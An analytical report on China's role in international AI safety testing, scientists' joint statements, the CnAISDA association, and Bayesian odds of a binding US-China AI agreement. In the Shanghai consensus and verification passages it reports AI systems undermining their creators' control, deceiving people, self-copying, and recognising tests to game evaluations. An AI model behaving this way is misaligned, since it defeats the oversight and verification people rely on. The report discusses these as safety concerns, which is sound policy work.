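# Chinese participation in international AI safety testing as evidence about a binding AI agreement

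## What is being forecast and how evidence moves a forecast

AI safety testing means checking whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. Companies test their own models, and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that test them too. Testing became a diplomatic matter in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

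China attended the summit and has taken part in some of what followed. Chinese scientists help write the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that grew out of the summit, and sign joint statements with Western colleagues. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. But China does not belong to the network in which those institutes compare their methods, and its official talks with the United States on AI risk resumed only in 2026.

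People who hope the two countries will accept common rules on advanced AI tend to read each of these steps as a sign that the rules are coming. How strong a sign each step is depends on what would count as rules and on how likely the step would be if no rules were coming.

### A binding agreement and its lookalikes

The event being forecast is a binding agreement, meaning one in which both China and the United States accept obligations under international law on the development, testing or release of advanced AI. Such obligations could include testing every model above a certain size before release, or capping the computing power a company may use to train a model.

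Whether an agreement is binding under international law depends on whether the states meant to create legal obligations between them, not on the document's title, so a "memorandum" can be binding and a "declaration" may not be. When US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments planned what AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* described as a protocol for best practices, to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the strongest models. Some protocols are treaties, but a protocol of best practices is not necessarily one. An agreement can count without a US Senate vote, since American presidents also bind the country through executive agreements.

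The forecast is about an agreement between both countries. Chinese conduct is evidence about China, and the United States could refuse whatever China does. After meeting Chinese president Xi Jinping in September 2026, Donald Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even a forecaster who became certain that China was willing would have to account for American reluctance. A forecast also needs an end date, because 4% by 2030 and 4% by 2050 are very different claims, but the arithmetic below works the same way for any date.

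The Bletchley Declaration is the best known of several existing arrangements that could be mistaken for a binding agreement. The UK government's press release (2023) called it a "world-first agreement", and in the everyday sense it was one, because 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed the same text. But no government undertakes in it to make a developer do anything. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) affirms that AI should be safe and that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, which includes testing. The signatories also "encourage" openness about plans to measure dangerous capabilities.

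Later events show how little the signatures bound anyone. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) records that a vice minister of science and technology led the Chinese delegation, and that the signatories resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier safety. A year later, ten other members started a network of safety institutes without China. It is unclear who was responsible for China's absence, but its absence broke no legal commitment.

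Voluntary commitments by companies are different again. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as DigiChina also notes, but its signature did not commit the Chinese state. In early December 2026, Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reported, six American companies set dates for carrying out their safety accord with the White House: external auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments are more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but they are still between one government and companies in its own country.

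A communication channel comes closer, because both governments create it. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing each announced "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, in nearly identical sentences quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Such a channel is for use after something has gone wrong. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other. Even if they made notification a legal duty, each country could still build and release whatever AI it liked.

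Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) took from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi asked for more communication on AI safety risks and said that AI must remain under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's report mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). There is no published text to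 hold either side to. Even a treaty limited to this rule would not count as the event being forecast, because the rule concerns only the use of AI in war.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an AI safety "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico. He would need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what form the pact would take. It would count as a binding agreement if it obliged both countries to test models before release, but not if it only repeated the Bletchley Declaration with more signatories.

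### Safety evaluations and safety institutes

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm, such as helping with a cyberattack or deceiving its users. The evaluators choose a harm and pick tasks that stand in for it, for example, asking the model to break into a practice computer system to test for cyberattacks. They run the model on the tasks, score the results, and keep logs so that others can check whether a failure came from the model or from a bug in the test.

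A low score can be hard to interpret. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluators gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's best performance "capability elicitation". The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes guidance that the testing network completed in 2026, which covers elicitation, the settings under which a model produces its answers, and the criteria for scoring them. Two competent teams that differ on these can reach different verdicts on the same model. If a treaty made a model's release depend on a test result, its parties would first have to settle such details, which is one reason to take technical exchanges seriously.

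An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies the risks of advanced AI and in some countries tests for them. The UK launched the world's first around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the government later told Parliament that the institute's job was to build the public sector's ability to test models and do research. Some institutes work mainly on privacy, bias or illegal content, while others concentrate on catastrophic risks (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). The British institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, whereas CnAISDA, a coalition of existing institutions, mainly represents China abroad.

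### Degrees of engagement

Possible forms of Chinese participation range from a professor's signature to steps China has never taken. They can usefully be ranked by how far each commits the Chinese state.

1. Scientists speak for themselves. They sign an open statement or join an unofficial dialogue, meaning talks between experts who do not represent their governments. The signature commits the person who signs.
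2. Scientists take part as their government's nominees, for instance on a panel that advises on an international report. The government has chosen someone, and it can still disown what that person writes.
3. A state-backed body deals with foreign institutes on the country's behalf, as CnAISDA does.
4. The government itself joins a network of institutes, or holds talks with another government on testing. Officials now speak for the state.
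5. Institutes of two or more countries design or run an evaluation together, which makes it a joint test. Each side shows the other how it works, and may learn things about its own companies' models that it would rather keep quiet.
6. Foreign testers get access to models before release. A developer lets outsiders examine its most valuable product, with its government's consent, at a time when a bad result could still delay the launch.

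Further down the list, the decision generally needs approval from higher up, and the state gives away something harder to take back. Joint tests require a good deal of trust even between friendly states. AISI reports that Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency between evaluators but would still withhold sensitive material such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons.

The order is rough. Government talks can be empty, and an observer may learn more from a serious joint test than from years of membership in a network. Events also don't have to happen in this order. A Chinese vice minister went to Bletchley more than a year before CnAISDA existed. The same event can also look different depending on who attended. DigiChina reports that individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings when the testing network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, though China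 was not a member.

Wording can also mislead here. Before the November 2026 summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be government talks about testing, and would not give American testers access to unreleased Chinese models or Chinese testers access to unreleased American ones.

Tests that a country runs on its own models and then publishes are not on the list. They show that the country has people who can do the work. Singer and colleagues report that several members of CnAISDA have run such tests. Some check for output that the government considers harmful to China's image, and others check whether a model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. An agreement would need this capacity, because a government that cannot test models cannot check whether its own companies obey a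 rule about testing. But a country may want good tests for its own reasons, such as regulating its companies or reassuring their customers, and publishing the results does not obligate it to other states. The United States, for example, has an institute that tests models for dangerous capabilities, even though its president is wary of new guardrails.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 4% is odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. The rule is then a single multiplication:

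odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the observation is if a binding agreement is coming than if it is not:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if an agreement follows) ÷ P(observation, if none follows)

A ratio above 1 raises the forecast, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

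Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a forecaster starts with a 4% probability of an agreement. Some form of Chinese participation then occurs, which the forecaster would expect in 90% of cases where an agreement follows and 75% of cases where none does. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2. Multiplying the starting odds of 1:24 by 1.2 gives 1.2:24, or 1:20. This is a probability of 1 in 21, about 4.8%.

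Counting cases shows why the change is so small. In this example, 40 of 1,000 possible futures lead to an agreement and 960 do not. China participates in the testing in 36 of the 40, but also in 720 of the 960. An observer who sees China participate could therefore be in any of 756 futures, of which 36 end in an agreement, which again gives 4.8%.

China would very likely take part in safety science if it were on its way to an agreement (90%), but it would probably take part even if it were not (75%), for prestige or for access to foreign research. Its participation is therefore only weak evidence that an agreement is coming. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, whereas raising the forecast from 4% to 50% would take a ratio of 24.

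With the same numbers, the forecast would change more if China did not participate, because participation was expected. The ratio would be 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4, and the forecast would drop from 4% to about 1.6%.

Likelihood ratios from separate observations can be multiplied only if each observation adds new information. A scientist who has signed one joint statement will probably sign the next, so five statements from the same circle are much weaker evidence than five independent statements. The percentages are judgements because there is no large set of comparable cases to count, though earlier treaties can inform them to some extent. Two careful people may well disagree about the percentages, but using the rule at least requires them to state where they disagree.

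### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- 1–2 November 2023: China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorse the Bletchley Declaration.
- 14 May 2024: Chinese and American officials hold talks on AI in Geneva.
- 21–22 May 2024: South Korea and the UK host the Seoul summit, where Zhipu AI signs the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- November 2024: Xi and President Joe Biden agree that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
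- November 2024: The International Network of AI Safety Institutes meets for the first time, in San Francisco.
- January 2025: Scientists led by Yoshua Bengio publish the first full International AI Safety Report.
- February 2025: CnAISDA launches alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- July 2025: The International Dialogues on AI Safety, private meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists, issue a joint statement in Shanghai.
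- December 2025: The network of institutes becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, where their delegations discuss AI guardrails.
- July 2026: The network meets in Seoul.
- 24 September 2026: China's commerce ministry announces a first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).
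- 25–26 September 2026: Washington and Beijing announce a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- 20 November 2026: Bessent describes their understanding on military AI.
- Early December 2026: American AI companies set deadlines under their accord with the White House.
- Later in December 2026: The United States is due to host the G20 summit in Miami, the expected place of the year's fourth Trump–Xi meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

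## Chinese scientists in international reports and joint statements

Some Chinese scientists take part in international work on AI safety as their government's nominees, and many more sign statements in their own names. Four who appear often are Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All four work for state institutions, so it can be hard to tell whether they are voicing their own opinions or trying out an idea the government already likes.

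### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley summit, Britain announced that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would lead a review of the evidence on advanced AI. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's notice on the review, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how developers can reduce it, but makes no specific policy recommendations.

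China is among the countries that nominated someone to the Expert Advisory Panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government's list of panel members, dated July 2025, between the report's two editions, gives Zeng Yi as the Chinese nominee. Yao and Zhang are two of the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 edition, prominent researchers who commented on the draft. Kwan Yee Ng, who works for the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, is the only writer listed with a Chinese employer. Eighteen organisations reviewed the draft on behalf of industry, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and South Korea's Naver. None was a Chinese AI developer, although a binding agreement would have to cover Chinese developers too.

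The panel has little power. Its members comment on a late draft, and the writers decide which comments to use. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and endorses no policy or regulatory approach. If members still disagree at the end, the UK government's procedures allow the writers to note a dissenting view. The members' only other task is to share and promote the findings in their own countries. The Chinese government therefore accepted no obligation by nominating Zeng.

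The choice of nominee is a little more informative. In July 2025 the American nominee was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. France had nominated its national coordinator for AI, and Britain the chief scientific adviser of a government department. China, like Brazil and India, nominated a professor, whose comments a government can disown more easily than those of a ministry's lawyer.

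Zeng has spoken openly about the dangers of AI, however. Besides his academy post, he directs a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, according to AIR Net (2025), an international research network whose launch he co-chaired. In his slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he rules out giving up "meaningful and sufficient human control" over AI. By the time of the July 2025 list, he had also signed a statement that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity within decades. A government that wanted to play down such dangers could easily have chosen someone else.

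The United States appears not to have nominated a panel member for the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues name 29 countries and three international organisations that did. The list matches the one from July 2025 except that the United States is missing. The 2026 list begins with "including", so an unnamed American nominee is possible, but it would be strange to name Rwanda and Ukraine and omit only the country with the most leading AI companies.

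Three months after the report came out, the same American administration that had withdrawn from the scientific review was discussing AI guardrails with officials in Beijing. A government can evidently leave the review and still negotiate, which suggests that a seat on the panel has little to do with willingness to make a deal. This applies to China's seat as well as to the American withdrawal, which would otherwise seem to outweigh China's participation because an agreement needs both countries.

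Bengio and colleagues also do not certify any country's safety measures. In their opening list of developments, they count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing risks in 2025, and they write that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some safety practices into law. They do not single out China for praise or criticism in that list.

### Four years of joint statements

Scientists attend the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in their own right and can go much further. Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first meeting in October 2023, and there have been four since. Each lasts a few days and produces a joint statement. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*,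 on the website of the research non-profit FAR.AI.

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and published its statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. Four of the 19 signatories came from Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Zeng, and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, released the full text as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories ask governments to monitor large data centres, require independent audits of the most capable models, and make developers register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. Developers would have to convince a regulator, both during training and before release, that a model will not cross agreed red lines. If a system did cross one, its operators would have to shut down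 every copy immediately.

The signatories also call on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. But each government would impose nearly all of these rules at home. The scientists ask for only two international measures, a "coordination process" and a global network of institutions that work on safety.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, was about the red lines. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* warns that unsafe AI could bring catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". The scientists want governments to prohibit the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks. As quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*,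 the cyber rule covers attacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and the weapons rule covers systems that "substantially increase" someone's ability to design such weapons. An inspector could not apply either rule until someone defined "serious" and "substantially". The deception rule protects the others because it forbids a system to mislead its creators about how likely it is to cross another line.

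Several Chinese company leaders signed in Beijing, including Zhipu AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang. Two months later, Zhipu signed the voluntary company commitments at the Seoul summit. This is consistent with the idea that such meetings prepare companies to make public promises, though one case is weak evidence.

On the second day the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page. The organisers do not name the officials, and officials can express enthusiasm for a foreign guest's proposal without committing to act on it.

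In Venice in September 2024, the scientists came closer to describing how a treaty would work. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) urges states to encourage AI safety institutes. By "global public good", the scientists mean that everyone benefits from AI safety whoever pays for it, so each country is tempted to leave the expense to others. Five months after the statement appeared, some of the same people helped launch CnAISDA.

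Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes requiring developers to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines. An international body would coordinate these authorities, which could, for instance, deny market access to developers that ignore global standards. The scientists write that states will have to go further in the long run. They also ask for research into ways to verify whether a developer or a state is telling the truth about safety. An agreement between rivals depends on such verification, and scientists can work on it before any government decides whether it wants an agreement.

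Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's government agency for digital media and communications, signed in Venice, so the format allows serving officials to sign. The organisers' page lists no Chinese signatory under a government title for that meeting. The closest was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who no longer represents the ministry.

### The Shanghai consensus

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. The subject was deception by AI systems.

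The central claim of the Shanghai consensus is that some present systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The propensity is more worrying than the capability, and the scientists support the claim with examples and case studies. They are more careful about future systems, writing that these "may deceive humans and escape our control", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an account of the conference and the events around it. Concordia AI is not neutral, because its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement, but it fairly points out that much of the text repeats earlier statements. The claim about present systems is new, since the earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future.

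The scientists say developers should have to provide assurance that their models are safe, including through rigorous evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page summarises these measures as mandatory, so governments would have to write them into law.

Governments are asked to set "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI describes these red lines as behavioural. The 2024 Beijing list included both behaviour, such as deceiving one's creators, and abilities, such as helping to design a weapon. Behaviour is in some ways easier to police, because a model that copies itself to another computer without permission leaves a trace that both sides can examine. A test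 of whether a model *could* help to design a weapon may fail to elicit an ability that the model has.

The deception that worries the scientists also makes their red lines harder to verify, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Inspectors would therefore need evidence beyond test scores, such as records of how a model behaves once people are using it. Each government would also have to believe results from the other's territory. A body that coordinates verification would have far less power than one that can send inspectors into a Chinese or an American data centre.

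The last request is for investment in systems that are safe by design, without needing safeguards added later. It is the easiest for governments to grant, because they can fund the research at home without giving outsiders access and would want the results even if they distrusted every other country.

The signatories include Bengio, Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Geoffrey Hinton. A mirror copy of IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* has a fuller list of 32 names, 15 of them Chinese figures or people at Chinese organisations. Two of the 15, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. Concordia AI says CAICT plays an important role in safety evaluation, policy advice and standards in China. People like these would probably draft any technical rules China had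 to write for an agreement, so their signatures matter more to a forecaster than another professor's would.

Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, did not sign, although he attended the meeting, his laboratory co-hosted it, and two of his researchers signed. Zeng Yi, who had signed all three earlier statements, is also missing from the list, as are Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance, who had signed in Beijing. The signatories from Chinese companies include Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up Stepfun, and Tian Tian, the chief executive of RealAI, but nobody from Alibaba, ByteDance or DeepSeek. No serving minister or Communist Party official signed. The American signatories include one researcher from Anthropic and no head of a leading AI company. People fail to sign statements for many ordinary reasons, and nothing suggests that anyone forbade Zhou to sign. But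 the list provides no evidence that support was spreading among the people who run China's largest AI developers.

After the meeting, the scientists presented the statement to Chinese officials and company executives. Around the same week, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and one of the Politburo's 24 members, and Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. According to Concordia AI, the official summaries of the two meetings do not specify which risks they discussed. Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety", which is compatible with almost any policy.

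The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the conference organisers released a few days later, is a better test of the scientists' influence. Concordia AI's list of its safety provisions includes shared platforms for mutually recognised safety testing and a global framework for sharing information about threats. The plan has no red lines and no international body for verification. It was issued by the conference, not the central government, and no public body is responsible for carrying it out. The organisers took up the scientists' ideas about testing but left out their ideas about prohibition, even though the plan bound nobody.

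### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, focused on AI-enabled attacks that could cause widespread harm to society. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, published the full statement in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The scientists predict that within a year, groups and individuals with minimal capacity will gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states have had. They expect biological misuse to follow more slowly. They mention loss of control over AI, the subject in Shanghai, mainly as a later danger.

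On cyberattacks, they recommend that the leading AI countries, "the US and China in particular", build their own capacity to evaluate what models can do. Governments and developers would then agree on capability thresholds. A model above a threshold would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay the release while defenders fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. The scientists want these rules "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

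This statement comes closer than any earlier IDAIS statement to asking for a binding agreement, although its wording is ambiguous. The "compact" could be a treaty between states, but because developers as well as governments would set the thresholds, it could equally be a contract or a law within each country. The Chinese version uses 法律契约, roughly "legal contract", which does not resolve the ambiguity. The scientists more clearly call for international action on sharing information about threats, describing arrangements between the leading countries as "essential". They also ask governments to coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

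The scientists consider delays especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer can never recall. Chinese companies release many of their best models in this form. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao and Zhang both signed. To their credit, they recommended a rule that would hamper their own country's developers, but Beijing has not accepted it.

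The new subject is also easier for two rival governments to discuss. Neither wants criminals to shut down its hospitals, and a rule against terrorist use requires neither to admit that its own companies may lose control of their products. A month after the London meeting, American and Chinese officials were planning their protocol to keep the strongest models away from criminals and terrorists. The scientists may have helped to suggest the idea, but it is at least as likely that both groups were reacting to the same rapid improvement in what AI could do to computer networks.

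### Singapore and the United Nations

Singapore has brought Chinese and Western experts together in a less political setting. A conference it hosted produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, dated 8 May 2025. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed, according to Singapore's own account, *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The conference organisers explain in SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that they aimed to identify technical research that people broadly agree is valuable. The topics include auditing methods, secure facilities for evaluations, the science of measuring AI risks, and ways to assess how likely a system is to escape control.

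Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Yao, Xue, Zhang and Brian Tse on its steering committee. Contributors included staff of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and South Korea's AI safety institute, as well as Hu Naying of CAICT and people from Huawei and Ant Group. This is a wider range of Chinese companies than signed the Shanghai consensus. A likely reason is that the Singapore document only sets out what researchers should study, so a company can support all of it without changing its next release. Agreement on how to measure risk would still be useful to anyone who later had to draft a rule.

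China has most openly supported scientific advice given through the United Nations. Zeng and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan both sat on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, as Concordia AI noted in 2024. The July 2025 action plan called for an early start to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a wider brief than Bengio's review. Every member state has a voice at the UN, and China has many friends there among developing countries. Its support for a UN panel may therefore reflect a preference about who runs AI governance more than a wish to limit the most capable models.

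### Reading the record as evidence

The case for optimism starts with these people's standing. Yao meets a member of the Politburo, CAICT's staff help to write China's standards, and the government chose Zeng to represent it on an international panel. If Chinese leaders were moving towards an agreement, they would need advisers who understood the subject and knew their foreign counterparts, and these are the obvious candidates. There is also some testimony that officials pay attention. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, credits the Oxford and Beijing statements with informing later official negotiations.

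"Informing" is a low standard, though. In 2023 and 2024 the scientists asked for registration of powerful models, independent audits, red lines and checks on compliance. By December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither had promised the other to register, audit or stop anything. If the scientists did influence the negotiations, they have so far mainly helped get the two governments to talk and have had very little effect on the content of an agreement.

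A wish to take part in international discussions of AI could also explain Beijing's goodwill. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that the government's support for CnAISDA "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation", and that the government's immediate priority has been AI innovation for economic growth. The same motive would account for a nominee on Bengio's panel. A seat takes up a professor's time and gives China a place among the countries that shape the world's view of AI, on a panel that the United States seems to have left. Beijing would want that place whether or not it meant to accept binding rules.

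The statements are harder to interpret, since the Chinese government did not write them. Yao and Zhang appear to believe what they signed, and would probably have signed it whenever the government allowed it. The main evidence about the government is therefore that it allowed them to sign. This is some evidence of its attitude to binding rules, as is its other conduct. The authorities let foreign scientists meet in Beijing and Shanghai to discuss prohibiting certain kinds of AI, and sent senior officials to hear the results. A state university then published the London statement in full, including the words "legal compact". A government firmly against binding rules might have discouraged all this, but one that had no view, or simply enjoyed the prestige, would have behaved in the same way.

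These estimates are rough and start from the same 4% forecast as before. Suppose China would nominate someone to Bengio's panel in 95% of the futures that lead to an agreement and in 90% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, which raises the forecast from 4% to 4.2%. Suppose also that Beijing would tolerate the joint statements in 99% of the futures with an agreement and 90% of those without. That ratio is 1.1, which on its own would raise the forecast from 4% to about 4.4%. The two increases overlap because many of the same people are involved.

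Someone who thinks Beijing controls its scientists more tightly would lower the 90% for the statements. At 70%, the ratio would be about 1.4 and the forecast 5.6%. Most of the reasonable disagreement is probably about this figure, and it concerns how Chinese politics works more than it concerns AI. The record gives some support to the view that Beijing's control is looser. Chinese scientists have signed such statements since October 2023, through good and bad periods in relations with Washington, and their willingness to sign has varied far less than Beijing's willingness to negotiate.

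A signature from a Chinese official who answers to the leadership would be stronger evidence of Beijing's interest in a binding agreement than a professor's signature. A serving Singaporean official signed the statement in Venice, so a Chinese vice minister could in principle sign the next one. If a vice minister signed a statement calling for a legal agreement on testing, the decision would be hard to explain by prestige alone, because Beijing can already gain that prestige by sending professors.

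## The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of the scientists who sign the joint statements also lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which claims to represent China. Eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched it on 11 February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris. Because CnAISDA is state-backed, its creation should be stronger evidence of Beijing's intentions than a professor's signature, but how much stronger depends on what the association can do and what the state's backing consists of.

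### Rival bids and a launch in Paris

The fullest account of CnAISDA's origins is the Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people and read hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. Some Chinese researchers began to want a Chinese institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. Several Chinese panellists publicly welcomed the idea at a Beijing Academy of AI conference in June 2024. In July, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang publicly argued for a Chinese institute that could join the growing international network, according to *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, a November 2024 article by Elmgren and Guest.

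Also in July 2024, the Communist Party's leaders held their Third Plenum, which set out economic and social plans for the next five years. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Singer and colleagues call this the party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then, but it is hard to know whether the party had rogue AI in mind or more familiar dangers such as data leaks. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", as DigiChina points out. The decision listed the goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, while the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in the party's newspaper, People's Daily, in favour of research on keeping general-purpose models safe and controllable.

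By then several groups were competing to become the national institute. One formed in Shanghai in July. Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance followed in September. It shortened its English name to "Beijing-AISI" and within weeks hosted the British institute for a meeting. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and his September speech at the United Nations included a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA later took the same name in Chinese. DigiChina found an older website under that Chinese name, first archived in September 2024, which listed no people or organisations.

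Elmgren and Guest thought this jockeying was one reason why China still had no institute in November 2024, when the international network held its first meeting. They also suggested that China wanted to lead on AI governance, and that copying a British and American invention would make it look like a follower. The third reason they suggested was that China would be embarrassed if it founded an institute to join a Western club and was then not invited. They expected China to either combine existing bodies into a consortium or recruit from them.

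China chose the consortium. CnAISDA's website was online by 6 February 2025, and the association launched on 11 February at an official side event of the Paris summit. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American AI safety organisation MIRI, wrongly gives the founding date as June 2025, probably because the Carnegie study it cites came out that month.

Xue Lan chaired the launch. He said that CnAISDA was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and would represent the Chinese side in dealings with other such institutes, according to *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), an account from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which he heads. More than 150 people registered. A Chinese vice premier was in Paris for the summit as Xi Jinping's special representative, but he is not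 on the institute's list of distinguished guests. The listed guest closest to a government official is the director of a laboratory at the industry ministry.

### Eight members instead of one agency

The members fall into roughly three groups, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* sorts them:

- universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
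- state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- government think tanks: CAICT, two of whose staff signed the Shanghai consensus, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

CCID is the surprising inclusion because it has had little to do with AI safety. It sits under the industry ministry and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the Chinese semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to handle administration, or to represent industrial development among the many people who worry about safety.

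The Beijing and Shanghai groups that had put themselves forward are not members. But Zeng, who runs the Beijing group, appears among CnAISDA's leaders as a professor at the Academy of Sciences.

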